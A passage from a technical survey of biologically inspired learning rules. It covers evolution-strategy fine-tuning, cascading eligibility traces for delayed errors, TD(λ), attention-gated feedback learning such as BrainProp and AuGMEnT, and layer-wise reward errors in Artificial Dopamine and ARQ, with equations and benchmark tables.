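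Fine-tuning is probably easier than training from scratch because backpropagation has already done most of the credit assignment. A pretrained language model can already read the question, handle numbers and write an answer. The reward only has to adjust how the model uses these abilities, and many different small changes to the weights can achieve that. In a network with random weights, the reward would have to guide the formation of every useful feature. Pretrained models also tolerate noise well. When Dailey and colleagues added noise to the 7-billion-weight model before fine-tuning, its average reward barely changed. The same amount of noise consistently lowered the reward after 100 updates and lowered it more after 500, so this tolerance shrinks as the model improves at the task.

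*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) supports this distinction, reporting that pretraining a language model with evolution strategies requires large populations. The distinction is not absolute, because Dailey and colleagues also trained an image network from random weights with only 16 copies. However, that network had just 60,000 weights and learned to classify MNIST digits.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) disputes that the sideways movement is harmless. It agrees that nearly all perturbations of a large model lie at almost 90 degrees to the useful direction, but concludes that the irrelevant changes accumulate and make direct evolution strategies ineffective and unstable. It proposes searching only among combinations of a few directions already known to reduce the loss. The results of Qiu and colleagues and of Dailey and colleagues suggest that the direct method can be effective, at least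 on short puzzle tasks. The concern about accumulated changes is harder to dismiss, because the reward in those experiments measured only the task being trained and would not have revealed damage to the model's other abilities.

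## Eligibility traces when feedback comes late

Reward-modulated STDP handles delayed feedback with an eligibility trace that starts to fade as soon as the neurons have fired. This works if little else happens before the feedback arrives, as in Izhikevich's sparsely active network. In a busier network, new activity keeps entering the trace during the delay. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fading trace with one that rises first and peaks when the feedback is due.

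### Why a fading trace credits the wrong events

Suppose a network sees a new image every 200 milliseconds, and the error for each image arrives 2 seconds late. When an error arrives, the network is processing the tenth image after the one that caused it. An exponential trace with a time constant of 2 seconds gives the current image a weight of 1 and the image that caused the error a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. The ten later images make up 63 percent of the trace's total weight, older images make up 33 percent, and the image that caused the error makes up only 3.5 percent.

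A different time constant does not help, because 2 seconds is already close to the best choice and the current image has the largest weight in every case.

The harm from pairing a late error with newer activity depends on the inputs. If images come in random order, the error for one image is unrelated to the activity that later images cause, so the mismatched updates mostly average out and act as noise. In a game or a video, successive inputs resemble each other, so the mistakes can become systematic.

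### A cascade that peaks at the right delay

A cascading eligibility trace passes the record of activity through a chain of $n$ stages. Ralambomihanta and colleagues modelled it on biochemical cascades, in which one reaction sets off the next. If $h(t)$ is the product of presynaptic activity and the slope of the receiving neuron's activation function, the stages follow

$$\frac{dh^1}{dt} = -\alpha h^1 + h(t), \qquad \frac{dh^k}{dt} = -\alpha h^k + h^{k-1}$$

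Every stage decays at the rate $\alpha$ and feeds the next. Only the last one multiplies the error signal. With one stage, this is the ordinary trace. With more, activity that occurred a time $t$ ago has the weight

$$g(t) \propto t^{\,n-1}e^{-\alpha t}$$

The first part grows with time and the second shrinks, and their product peaks at $t = (n-1)/\alpha$. To put the peak at a delay $T$, the designer sets $\alpha = (n-1)/T$. The standard deviation of the curve, which measures its width, is then $\sqrt{n}\,T/(n-1)$. For a delay of 2 seconds, the weight is distributed as follows:

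| Stages | Peak | Standard deviation | Weight on the last 1.5 s | Weight on 1.5 to 2.5 s ago | Weight on older activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 2.0 s | 53% | 19% | 29% |
| 2 | 2 s | 2.8 s | 17% | 18% | 64% |
| 6 | 2 s | 1.0 s | 18% | 42% | 41% |
| 10 | 2 s | 0.7 s | 15% | 54% | 31% |

Adding a second stage moves the trace's peak to the correct time, but events at that time get no more weight than before. It also spreads the misplaced credit more thinly, so each wrong event receives less. Greater precision requires progressively more stages, because the trace's width shrinks only with the square root of their number. The width also grows in proportion to the delay. For a delay of 10 seconds, a ten-stage trace has a standard deviation of 3.5 seconds, or about 18 images.

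Subtracting one exponential trace from another also produces a delayed peak. He and colleagues had done something similar with their separate traces for strengthening and weakening. The resulting weight is

$$g(t) = e^{-\gamma_P t} - e^{-\gamma_D t}, \qquad \text{with its peak at } T = \frac{\ln\gamma_D - \ln\gamma_P}{\gamma_D - \gamma_P}$$

where $\gamma_P$ is the slower decay rate and $\gamma_D$ the faster. Apart from its scale, this is the curve of a two-stage cascade whose stages decay at different rates. It is narrowest when the two rates are nearly equal, so with a peak at 2 seconds its standard deviation cannot fall below 2.8 seconds.

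Daley, Machado and White (2024) point out in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* that Klopf's 1972 theory already described eligibility that rises before it falls. Barto, Sutton and Anderson later simplified this to a sudden jump followed by decay. The dopamine experiments in the striatum, where a signal worked after 2 seconds but not immediately, fit Klopf's shape better than the simplified version.

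If the delay is known, a computer can avoid the approximation. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) pairs each late learning signal with the exact value of the trace at the earlier time step. This uses more memory, since a full record of 10 seconds in steps of 200 milliseconds takes 50 numbers per connection, whereas a ten-stage cascade takes ten.

### Image recognition with late errors

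Ralambomihanta and colleagues tested the cascade on MNIST with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, and on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. The program calculated every neuron's error exactly, as backpropagation does, and delivered it to all layers at once after the delay. Each neuron therefore had its own correct third factor, and the trace only had to match it to the right moment, so these experiments test only temporal credit assignment. A late scalar reward would be much harder to use, because the network would also have to work out which neurons contributed to it.

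PaperNotes' *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, a third-party summary of the version published in 2026, lists these test accuracies:

| Task and delay | 1 stage | 2 stages | 6 stages | 10 stages | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 s | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| MNIST, 10 s | 89% | 91% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 s | 62% | 66% | 74% | 77% | 81% |
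| CIFAR-10, 10 s | 47% | 53% | 57% | 60% | 81% |

On MNIST, ordinary traces worked with delays of up to 2 seconds, or ten images. Ralambomihanta and colleagues write that performance breaks down from 4 seconds, but that overstates the decline if an ordinary trace still reached 95 percent accuracy. Cascades kept accuracy high up to 10 seconds, or 50 images. Beyond that, only a perfect memory of the earlier activity was good enough.

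On CIFAR-10, ordinary traces lost accuracy at every delay tested. A ten-stage cascade recovered most of the loss at 2 seconds but less than half at 10. The gap between ordinary traces and the cascade was even wider on Tiny ImageNet, according to PaperNotes. With a delay of only 1 second, accuracy was 9.7 percent with an ordinary trace and 34.3 percent with a ten-stage cascade, compared with 40.6 percent for backpropagation. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs, the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each delay and number of stages, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the differences there.

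On CIFAR-10, more stages brought the weight updates closer to the true gradient, as measured by cosine similarity, at delays of 1 and 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the alignment dropped even with ten stages, as expected, because the trace widens with the delay.

### The traces of TD(λ)

Reinforcement learning has a different kind of eligibility trace, which bridges the time between a prediction and the rewards that follow it. In the standard algorithm, TD(λ), the critic's weights $w$ change by

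$$z_t = \gamma\lambda z_{t-1} + \nabla \hat{v}(S_t), \qquad \Delta w = \alpha\,\delta_t z_t$$

Here $\hat{v}(S_t)$ is the predicted future reward in state $S_t$, $\nabla\hat{v}$ is its slope with respect to each weight, $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is now the learning rate. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the credit reaches.

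Suppose an agent walks through five positions and receives a reward of 1 at the end, with every prediction still at zero and no discounting. The only nonzero temporal-difference error is 1, at the last step. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the predictions for the five positions rise in proportion to 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, only the prediction for the last position changes on this run, and with $\lambda = 1$, all five rise equally.

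With a higher $\lambda$, learning relies less on the critic's next prediction, which may be wrong, and more on the rewards that followed, which are right on average but vary with everything else that happened along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) describes intermediate values as balancing speed, noise and the quality of the solution.

It makes sense for TD(λ) to give the most credit to the latest state, because the temporal-difference error at each step is primarily a correction to the prediction just made. Daley and colleagues proved that, with suitable learning rates, learning converges to the correct values if the credit for each state never increases with time. They also showed that delayed credit can make learning fail, using an example with two states and no rewards, where both predictions should end at zero. At each step, the system stays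 in its current state with probability 0.4 and otherwise switches to the other, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the predictions are +1 and −1, the average temporal-difference error in the first state is 0.9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × −1) − 1 = −1.18, which correctly lowers its prediction. In the second state it is +1.18. If each state instead learns only from the error one step later, the average correction for the first state is 0.9 × (0.4 × −1.18 + 0.6 × 1.18) = +0.21, because the system usually moves from there to the second state. The prediction of +1 therefore rises, and by the same reasoning the prediction of −1 falls. Both continue to move away from zero without limit.

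This result does not count against cascades, because the example delays only the credit. If the error is also late, a trace that peaks after the same delay aligns the two in time.

The two kinds of trace also play different roles in credit assignment. In a deep network, TD(λ) uses backpropagation to calculate $\nabla\hat{v}$, which assigns credit across the weights, and the trace only carries that credit forward in time. Such traces were rare in deep networks until recently because researchers widely believed they did not work there. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count the cascade paper among the recent work that has changed this view.

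Modern training methods give every weight its own learning rate and keep changing it. That rate must enter the eligibility trace together with the activity, because otherwise later changes to the rate would rescale the credit for earlier activity. Agents trained with an optimiser designed to meet this condition matched or beat PPO on most simulated robot tasks, without storing past experience for later training.

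### Both traces in one agent

Ralambomihanta and colleagues combined the two kinds of trace in an actor-critic. The cascade matched a late error signal to earlier activity in the actor's neurons, and a TD(λ) trace then held the resulting gradient for the temporal-difference error. Only the actor learned from late signals, while the critic learned by ordinary backpropagation without a delay.

PaperNotes gives these average scores, each from three runs:

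| Task and delay | 1 stage | 10 stages | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole), 64 s | 120 | 493 | 493 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), 32 s | 107 | 224 | 254 |
| MinAtar Space Invaders (a simplified arcade game), 8 s | 34 | 85 | 298 |

In Space Invaders, cascades reached at most half the score of a perfect memory, even at the shortest delay tested, 1.2 seconds. Ralambomihanta and colleagues suggest that precise timing matters most in complex tasks where successive inputs depend on each other. That is plausible, but Space Invaders differs from the two easier tasks in other ways, including its image inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

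The cascade also helped spiking neurons. On LunarLander with a 32-second delay, PaperNotes reports a score of −136 for ordinary traces and 122 for a five-stage cascade.

### Delays of two minutes per layer

The most speculative experiment concerns chemical signals that travel along a neuron's axon from its synapses back to the cell body. They pass through the same connections as the forward signal, so they could in principle carry information about the weights and avoid the weight transport problem. Most theorists dismissed them because they are slow. At about 1.3 micrometres per second, a signal takes two minutes to cover 160 micrometres, a typical distance between connected neurons in the cortex.

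If errors moved this way, the delays would add up. In the simulation, the last layer received its error immediately, the layer before it after two minutes, the one before that after four, and so on. At five images per second, two minutes is 600 images, far too many for a cascade to separate.

Ralambomihanta and colleagues therefore let only the 1.25 percent of images with the largest losses enter the trace, which leaves one image every 16 seconds on average. A ten-stage trace that peaks at two minutes has a standard deviation of 42 seconds, so it still mixes several images. Selecting images this way also requires a second signal, which must reach the whole network quickly and trigger recording at the synapses.

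More stages again gave faster learning and higher accuracy on both image sets. Because the last layer had no delay, the improvement must have come from the hidden layers. But the updates matched the true gradient less well in earlier layers, and adding stages did not fully correct this. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 1.6 million steps, compared with 20,000 in the experiments with shorter delays. The simulation also assumed that each neuron stores the slope of its activation function for the right length of time, which would require another memory in the cell body.

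Given these results, slow chemical signals could carry credit across one or two layers, but not through a deep network. In experiments on cultured neurons, changes in synaptic strength likewise spread backwards by only one synaptic step. *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (2025) found a similar limit in networks that run in continuous time. Networks that sent errors back layer by layer tolerated less delay because the path was longer. In that model, the window for plasticity also had to last about 40 times as long as each input.

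### Unknown and variable delays

A cascade's performance depends on how accurately the delay is estimated. On LunarLander with a true delay of 32 seconds, PaperNotes reports that peaks set between about 30 and 38 seconds generally worked best. Cascades with more stages suffered more from a wrong setting, because their narrower traces can miss the relevant activity altogether. PaperNotes also reports preliminary results from an attempt to learn the decay rate $\alpha$ by weight perturbation.

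Varying delays remove most of a cascade's advantage. In another set of CIFAR-10 runs with an average delay of 2 seconds, ten stages beat an ordinary trace by 10 percentage points when the delay was constant, but by only 1 point when it varied most. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Ralambomihanta and colleagues added that some delays are fixed features of neural processing or sensory feedback. Cascades suit these delays, but the time between an action and its reward usually depends on what the animal does next, and no single peak fits it. A trained critic handles this kind of delay better because its temporal-difference error arrives before the reward, so a short trace is enough.

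Even a trace with perfect timing credits only the sequence of events that took place. If two routes lead to the same door and the agent finds a reward behind it, an ordinary trace credits the route just taken and leaves the other unchanged. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) proposes learning the average trace that leads to each state, so that both routes gain credit. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, likewise consider closeness in time too simple a guide to credit in complex environments. They work on hindsight methods, which use the observed outcome to estimate how much each earlier action contributed to it.

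## Reward errors directed by attention feedback or split by layer

In the cascade experiments, every hidden neuron received its own exact error, which isn't available to a network that learns from reward alone. Perturbation learning estimates these errors from noise over many trials, but at least two other methods don't need the noise. Attention-gated learning keeps one reward prediction error for the whole network and uses feedback from the chosen action to measure each neuron's influence on the choice. Artificial Dopamine makes every layer predict future reward and gives each layer its own error.

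### Feedback from the chosen action

Roelfsema and Van Ooyen (2005) introduced the first approach, called AGREL, in *Attention-gated reinforcement learning of internal representations for classification*. They started from the problem that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot efficiently identify the early neurons that were decisive for a response. AGREL adds a feedback signal from the output layer that restricts learning to those neurons. They call this signal attentional because neurons in sensory areas become more active when they contribute to a selected action.

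In the version described below, each output unit estimates the reward for one action, and the network usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The chosen unit's activity is then set to 1 and that of all other output units to 0, and the chosen unit sends its activity back through feedback connections. Once the reward is known, the whole network receives the reward prediction error $\delta = r - q_a$, where $r$ is the reward and $q_a$ is the estimate for the chosen action $a$.

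Suppose two hidden neurons, C and D, receive an input of 1 through weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and pass on what they receive. Their weights to the chosen output unit are +0.5 and −0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the feedback connections have the same weights as the forward ones, C receives feedback of +0.5 and D of −0.5. A reward of 1 gives $\delta = 0.8$, and no reward gives $\delta = -0.2$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and fixed output weights, the input weights change as follows:

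| Signal and outcome | Change for C | Change for D | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error × feedback, reward | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Error × feedback, no reward | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.19 |
| Error alone, reward | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0.20 |
| Error alone, no reward | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

With feedback, the estimate moves towards the reward in both cases, but with the broadcast error alone, the two changes cancel and the estimate stays the same.

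### Why the product equals the gradient

The changes in the first two rows are the ones backpropagation would make if it tried to reduce the squared error of the chosen unit, $E = \tfrac12 (r - q_a)^2$. Let $v_{ij}$ be the weight from input $j$ to hidden neuron $i$, and $w_{ai}$ the weight from that neuron to the chosen unit. An increase in $v_{ij}$ raises the neuron's summed input in proportion to $x_j$. This raises its activity in proportion to the slope $\phi'(h_i)$, which in turn raises the estimate in proportion to $w_{ai}$. Multiplying these effects gives

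$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial v_{ij}} = \underbrace{(r - q_a)}_{\text{reward error}}\;\underbrace{w_{ai}}_{\text{feedback}}\;\phi'(h_i)\,x_j$$

For neuron C this is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.4, and for neuron D it is −0.4. Multiplying these values by the learning rate gives the changes in the table.

The same separation works in deeper networks. On its way back, backpropagation only multiplies errors by weights and slopes and adds the results, so doubling the output error doubles every hidden error. If only one output unit has an error, that error is a common factor of all the hidden errors. The network can therefore send back a 1 in its place and multiply by $\delta$ at each connection afterwards:

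$$f_i = \sum_k w_{ki}\,\phi'(h_k)\,f_k, \qquad \Delta v_{ij} = \eta\,\delta\,f_i\,\phi'(h_i)\,x_j$$

The feedback $f_i$ measures how much the chosen estimate would rise if neuron $i$ became slightly more active. It doesn't depend on the reward, so it can travel back before the outcome is known, whereas backpropagation can't start until the error is known.

*Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema, 2020) uses these equations to extend AGREL from one hidden layer to as many as eight. The paper calls the result BrainProp and describes it as equivalent to backpropagation for one output unit at a time. If a network with three output units picks class 1 when class 2 is correct, supervised backpropagation corrects all three outputs, whereas BrainProp only lowers the estimate for class 1, because the feedback doesn't identify the correct class. If the network tried every class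 once before changing any weights, the changes would add up to those of backpropagation on the squared error, but with 200 classes, each image would have to be presented 200 times.

In practice, the network picked the class with the highest estimate 98 percent of the time and otherwise drew a class at random, favoring those with higher estimates. It therefore trained some outputs far more often than others, and its average update differed from the supervised one. The equivalence is exact only for the error of the chosen class.

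### Three factors or four

Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema (2015), in *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories*, call this a four-factor rule. The factors are presynaptic activity, the state of the postsynaptic neuron, feedback from the chosen action, and the reward prediction error. In the classification by Gerstner and colleagues, the last two combine into one neuron-specific third factor, $M_i = \delta f_i$, so this is a Type 3 rule. Counting the two separately is useful because they can travel by different routes. A chemical could broadcast $\delta$, but $f_i$ needs wiring that reaches the right neurons.

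The feedback also provides nearly all the spatial credit assignment, because the broadcast error is the same for C and D and determines only how much the network should raise or lower its estimate.

The postsynaptic factor is the slope of the neuron's activation function, and Pozzi and Rombouts used different functions. In BrainProp, hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero below a threshold and their summed input above it. Their slope is 0 when they are silent and 1 when they are active, so silent neurons neither learn nor pass feedback on. Pozzi and colleagues compare this with recordings in which attention strongly affected sensory neurons already driven by a stimulus and weakly affected others.

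The comparison with attention is less convincing for neuron D. Its feedback is negative even though it is active, whereas attention is best known for increasing activity. The NeurIPS reviews of *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (2020) include a related objection. The feedback has no fixed relation to a neuron's own output, so something other than the ordinary membrane voltage would have to carry it to the synapses. The apical dendrites are a candidate, since Francioni and colleagues recorded signals of opposite sign there in neurons with opposite roles.

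### Storing the feedback until the reward arrives

Rombouts and colleagues designed their version, AuGMEnT, for tasks in which the reward comes several actions later. Each connection stores the product of the first three factors in an eligibility trace, which they call a tag:

$$\text{Tag}_{ij} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\text{Tag}_{ij} + x_j\,\phi'(h_i)\,f_i, \qquad \Delta v_{ij} = \beta\,\delta\,\text{Tag}_{ij}$$

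$\alpha$ sets how quickly the tag decays, and $\beta$ is the learning rate. The error is now a temporal-difference error, $\delta = r + \gamma q_{a'} - q_a$, which compares the old estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next action, $a'$. For C and D, the tags would start at +0.5 and −0.5. If they had halved by the time $\delta$ arrived, both weight changes would be half as large but still have the right signs.

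Rombouts and colleagues tested the rule on tasks that neuroscientists had used with monkeys. In one, a cue appears briefly on the left or right of a screen. After a delay, the network has to look towards where the cue was or away from it, depending on the colour of a mark in the centre. The network had only seven hidden units, four of which were memory units that added up their input over the trial. The connections to these memory units kept a separate record of past input, so later feedback could be linked to the cue that had caused the activity.

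Of 10,000 networks, 9,945 learned the task within 25,000 trials, typically after about 4,100. Without the small extra reward for looking at the central mark, the success rate fell to 76 percent. In a version of the task where the mark's colour did not matter, the memory units learned to represent the cue's position but not the colour. This selectivity is better evidence than success on XOR that reward shapes a hidden layer, although the network was very small.

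### How the feedback weights come to match

The rule works only if the feedback reaching a neuron reflects that neuron's forward influence. In AuGMEnT, the forward and feedback weights become similar because they learn by the same rule. The forward connection from hidden neuron $j$ to the chosen unit changes according to the reward error and the activity of each unit. The feedback connection joins the same two units, so it can use the same quantities and change by the same amount.

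Suppose the forward weight starts at +0.1 and the feedback weight at −0.1. If learning adds 0.5 to both, they become 0.6 and 0.4. They still differ by 0.2, but they now have the same sign and similar sizes. A slow decay of both weights would also shrink the difference. But some hidden neurons receive feedback of the wrong sign until the weights have grown.

In their image experiments, Pozzi and colleagues set the feedback weights equal to the forward ones instead of relying on this process. They assumed that the weights match between cortical columns, groups of hundreds of cells, even if they don't match between single neurons. A reviewer replied that the need for matching weights was the main complaint about backpropagation, and that sending activity back through identical weights was no more plausible than sending errors. The same reviewer later welcomed evidence in the researchers' response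 that BrainProp could learn approximately matching weights. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer still asked for a clear statement that the method was not a complete solution, because the matching weights and the timing of forward and feedback signals remained open questions.

### Image recognition from right and wrong

In the image experiments, BrainProp received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Backpropagation received the correct class every time. The results are averages over ten runs, and the numbers of epochs show when training stopped improving:

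| Images and network | BrainProp accuracy | Backpropagation accuracy | BrainProp epochs | Backpropagation epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.7% | 98.5% | 51 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, eight hidden layers | 88.9% | 88.5% | 105 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100, eight hidden layers | 59.6% | 63.4% | 218 | 101 |
| Tiny ImageNet, eight hidden layers | 47.5% | 47.4% | 328 | 101 |
| CIFAR-100, locally connected | 30.0% | 31.5% | 229 | 43 |

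CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. A locally connected network is like a convolutional one, except that it learns separate weights for every position in the image, as a brain would have to.

BrainProp's most impressive result is on Tiny ImageNet. On the same images, Dalm and colleagues needed 100 noise samples per update for node perturbation to follow backpropagation's learning curve. BrainProp needs no noise in the hidden neurons because the feedback directly provides their influence on the output.

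The comparison is imperfect because the backpropagation networks used a different loss function, designed for classification, and their accuracy on Tiny ImageNet varied widely between runs. The networks were also modest by the standards of image recognition, but they were deep enough to show that a single broadcast error can train many layers if accurate feedback accompanies it.

Pozzi and colleagues report that BrainProp is slower than backpropagation by a factor of 1 to 3.5, but their own locally connected network on CIFAR-100 took more than five times as many epochs. The measure is also uncertain because training stopped after 45 epochs without improvement, which can end a slow learner's training too early. One reviewer judged from the published learning curves that BrainProp was closer to five or ten times slower.

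Either figure is small for a task with 200 classes. At first, a guess on Tiny ImageNet is right about once in 200, or about 500 times per pass through the 100,000 training images. The network learns little from wrong guesses at this stage, because the estimates are close to zero and so is $\delta$. The curves show the network learning the classes one at a time, in steps that are clearest on MNIST. Once it recognises most classes, correct answers produce small errors, and the network learns mostly from the images it still gets wrong.

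### Later attention-gated networks

BrainProp chooses one action from a list. The meta-review therefore limited the method's scope to such choices, and another reviewer saw no clear way to extend it to continuous actions such as the force on a joint. Rombouts, van Ooyen and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem for AGREL by proposing a way for the network to learn outputs with several parts from one scalar reward.

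More recent work applies the rule to networks with loops. *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning* (2024) trained networks to trace curves and search for a colour. During tracing, extra activity spread gradually along the target curve, as it does in the visual cortex of monkeys. In April 2026, *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* extended the approach to separating an image into objects.

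Learning in the 2026 model has three phases. First, activity circulates until it stops changing, or for at most 30 time steps. The network then chooses an eye movement, and the chosen unit sends feedback through an "accessory network", which calculates each neuron's influence on the choice. Finally, the reward error arrives and the weights change. This avoids backpropagation through time, but the accessory network is a transposed copy of the main one, with the same weights in the reverse direction, so the weight transport problem has moved into a separate circuit.

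*An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) adapts AGREL to spiking networks and uses it to keep updating a network that interprets brain signals. A correct choice gives $\delta = 1 - z_c$, where $z_c$ is the activity of the correct unit, and any wrong choice gives $\delta = -1$. A wrong choice therefore produces a large update even when the network's confidence in it was low.

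### A separate reward error for each layer

Attention-gated feedback still has to travel from the output to the first layer. In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this. They drew on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum where dopamine concentration is similar around neighbouring synapses but can differ between regions. They asked whether such regional error signals are enough to coordinate learning.

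Their algorithm, Artificial Dopamine, takes its main idea from Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 Forward-Forward algorithm. Hinton found that a layer trained only on its own objective can still learn features that help the next layer. Forward-Forward layers distinguish real data from fake, while each layer in Artificial Dopamine, called a cell, predicts the future reward for every possible action.

At time $t$, the cell in layer $l$ receives the current activity of the layer below and the activity of the layer above from the previous time step. Joined into one list, these form its input, $z = [h_t^{l-1}, h_{t-1}^{l+1}]$. The cell then calculates

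$$h_i = \text{relu}\Big(\sum_j W_{ij} z_j\Big), \qquad A_{ai} = \tanh\Big(\sum_j U_{aij} z_j\Big), \qquad Q_a = \sum_i A_{ai}\,h_i$$

The activities $h_i$ go to the neighbouring layers. $Q_a$ is the cell's prediction for action $a$, and the attention weight $A_{ai}$, between −1 and +1, sets how much neuron $i$ counts towards it. Unlike an ordinary weight, $A_{ai}$ changes with the input, which lets a single layer represent more complicated relationships. The agent averages the predictions of all layers and usually takes the action with the highest average.

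Each cell then computes its own temporal-difference error:

$$\delta^l = r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}^l_{\text{next}} - Q^l_a$$

Here $\hat{Q}^l_{\text{next}}$ is the layer's prediction for its best next action, computed with an older copy of its weights to keep learning stable. All layers receive the same reward, so their errors differ only because their predictions do. If the episode ends with a reward of 1 and two layers had predicted 0.2 and 0.7, their errors are 0.8 and 0.3.

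The connections from upper to lower layers carry activity but no error. They let a lower layer use what an upper layer computed one step earlier, which often remains useful because successive moments in a game are similar. But the upper layer gets no signal about whether its activity helped the layer below, so it learns features only for its own prediction, and the lower layer has to use those features as they are.

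### Fourteen tasks and three baselines

Guan and colleagues tested Artificial Dopamine on 14 tasks in three groups:

- Five simplified Atari games from MinAtar: Seaquest, Breakout, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders.
- Five simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Walker Walk, Walker Run, Hopper Hop, Cheetah Run and Reacher Hard.
- Four classic control tasks: Cart Pole, Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and Acrobot.

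For the games and the classic tasks, the baseline was DQN, a standard method that uses backpropagation to train a deep network to predict the value of each action. For the robot tasks, the baselines were published results from SAC, a strong actor-critic method, and TD-MPC2, which also learns a model of its environment and plans with it.

On the games, Artificial Dopamine was about level with DQN on Breakout, slightly better on Asterix and Freeway, and worse on Seaquest and Space Invaders. On the robot tasks it came close to SAC and TD-MPC2 but needed somewhat more experience. It beat DQN on all four classic tasks, though narrowly on Lunar Lander and Acrobot. Artificial Dopamine can only choose from a list of actions, so Guan and colleagues reduced the robots' continuous controls to a few options. This complicates the comparison, because it slows learning but can also make such tasks easier.

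Learning also relied on replaying random batches of 512 experiences from a store of several million. The experiments therefore do not show how the layer errors would perform in a system that must learn from each event as it happens, with only a fading trace.

### What happens without the downward connections

The ablations, which removed one part at a time, suggest that activity passed between layers matters as much as the separate errors. Without the downward connections, scores fell moderately in most games and collapsed in Seaquest and Asterix. A single-layer network did worse than the full one in all five games and also failed at Seaquest and Asterix. Widening the single layer from 400 neurons to 600 or 800 made no noticeable difference in those two games.

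In Seaquest, the curves for a single layer and for three layers without downward connections coincide, so adding two layers with their own reward errors did not help until the upper layers could also send activity down.

Seaquest is a submarine game in which the player shoots enemies but must surface regularly, with a rescued diver aboard, to refill the oxygen tank. The reduced networks often surfaced at random or without a diver. The full network learned to conserve oxygen, sometimes to excess. In some runs it survived more than 1,500 steps per episode over several thousand episodes. DQN scored higher even though its average stayed below 800 steps.

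Artificial Dopamine can also classify images if each cell predicts a class instead of an action value. In a four-layer network with 2,000 neurons per layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.4 percent in the first layer to 54.4, 56.1 and 57.3 percent in the next three. Later layers build on earlier ones, but each adds less than the one before. On MNIST, the first layer reached 98.3 percent and the best layer 98.8 percent.

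### Derivatives inside a layer

Guan and colleagues conclude that distributed errors alone may be sufficient for coordinated learning. Their algorithm does stop errors from travelling between layers, but inside each cell it performs gradient descent on the squared layer error. Working out that gradient for the action taken gives two updates:

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \eta\,\delta^l\,A_{ai}\,\mathbf{1}[h_i > 0]\,z_j, \qquad \Delta U_{aij} = \eta\,\delta^l\,h_i\,(1 - A_{ai}^2)\,z_j$$

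The expression $\mathbf{1}[h_i > 0]$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. In the first update, $A_{ai}$ replaces the feedback $f_i$ used in attention-gated learning. If two neurons in a cell have attention weights of +0.5 and −0.5 for the action taken, the same reward error must change their input weights in opposite directions, as for C and D. Without $A_{ai}$, the input weights of neurons that lower the prediction would change in the wrong direction.

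The second update is closer to a pure three-factor rule. Because $h_i$ is never negative, raising an attention weight can only raise the prediction or leave it unchanged, so the layer error has the right sign for every attention weight for the chosen action. Each weight's update still requires the activity of its neuron $i$. Training these weights with $W$ fixed would show how much a shared layer error can achieve without the neuron-specific factor.

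Artificial Dopamine thus combines a layer-wise reward error with one step of backpropagation inside each layer. That step is short because every neuron contributes directly to its own layer's prediction, rather than through the weights of later layers. The network's design therefore makes spatial credit assignment easier. Guan and colleagues do not claim a biological counterpart for the attention mechanism, and they note that neurons in the nucleus accumbens have no clear layers.

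Some versions need more derivatives than the two equations show. For the robot tasks, Guan and colleagues saved computation by building the attention matrix from two smaller ones, and training the first requires passing derivatives back through the second. A later paper's pseudocode for Artificial Dopamine also includes layer normalisation, which rescales each neuron according to the activity of the whole layer. The derivative of this step depends on all the neurons in the layer, so a synapse could not calculate it from local activity and one broadcast number.

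### A successor with more local computation

That later paper is by Wu and Ren (2025), in *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions*. In their method, ARQ, a cell receives a candidate action as part of its input and produces a list of numbers $y_i$ of any length. The predicted reward is the standard deviation of that list. The cell can therefore use as many neurons as needed, whereas in Artificial Dopamine the final output has one number per action. These are the average scores on the MinAtar games over five runs:

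| Game | DQN | Artificial Dopamine | ARQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 55.9 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Breakout | 27.1 | 63.8 | 87.8 |
| Space Invaders | 188 | 363 | 545 |
| Seaquest | 38.0 | 27.8 | 96.5 |
| Asterix | 13.6 | 22.0 | 35.3 |

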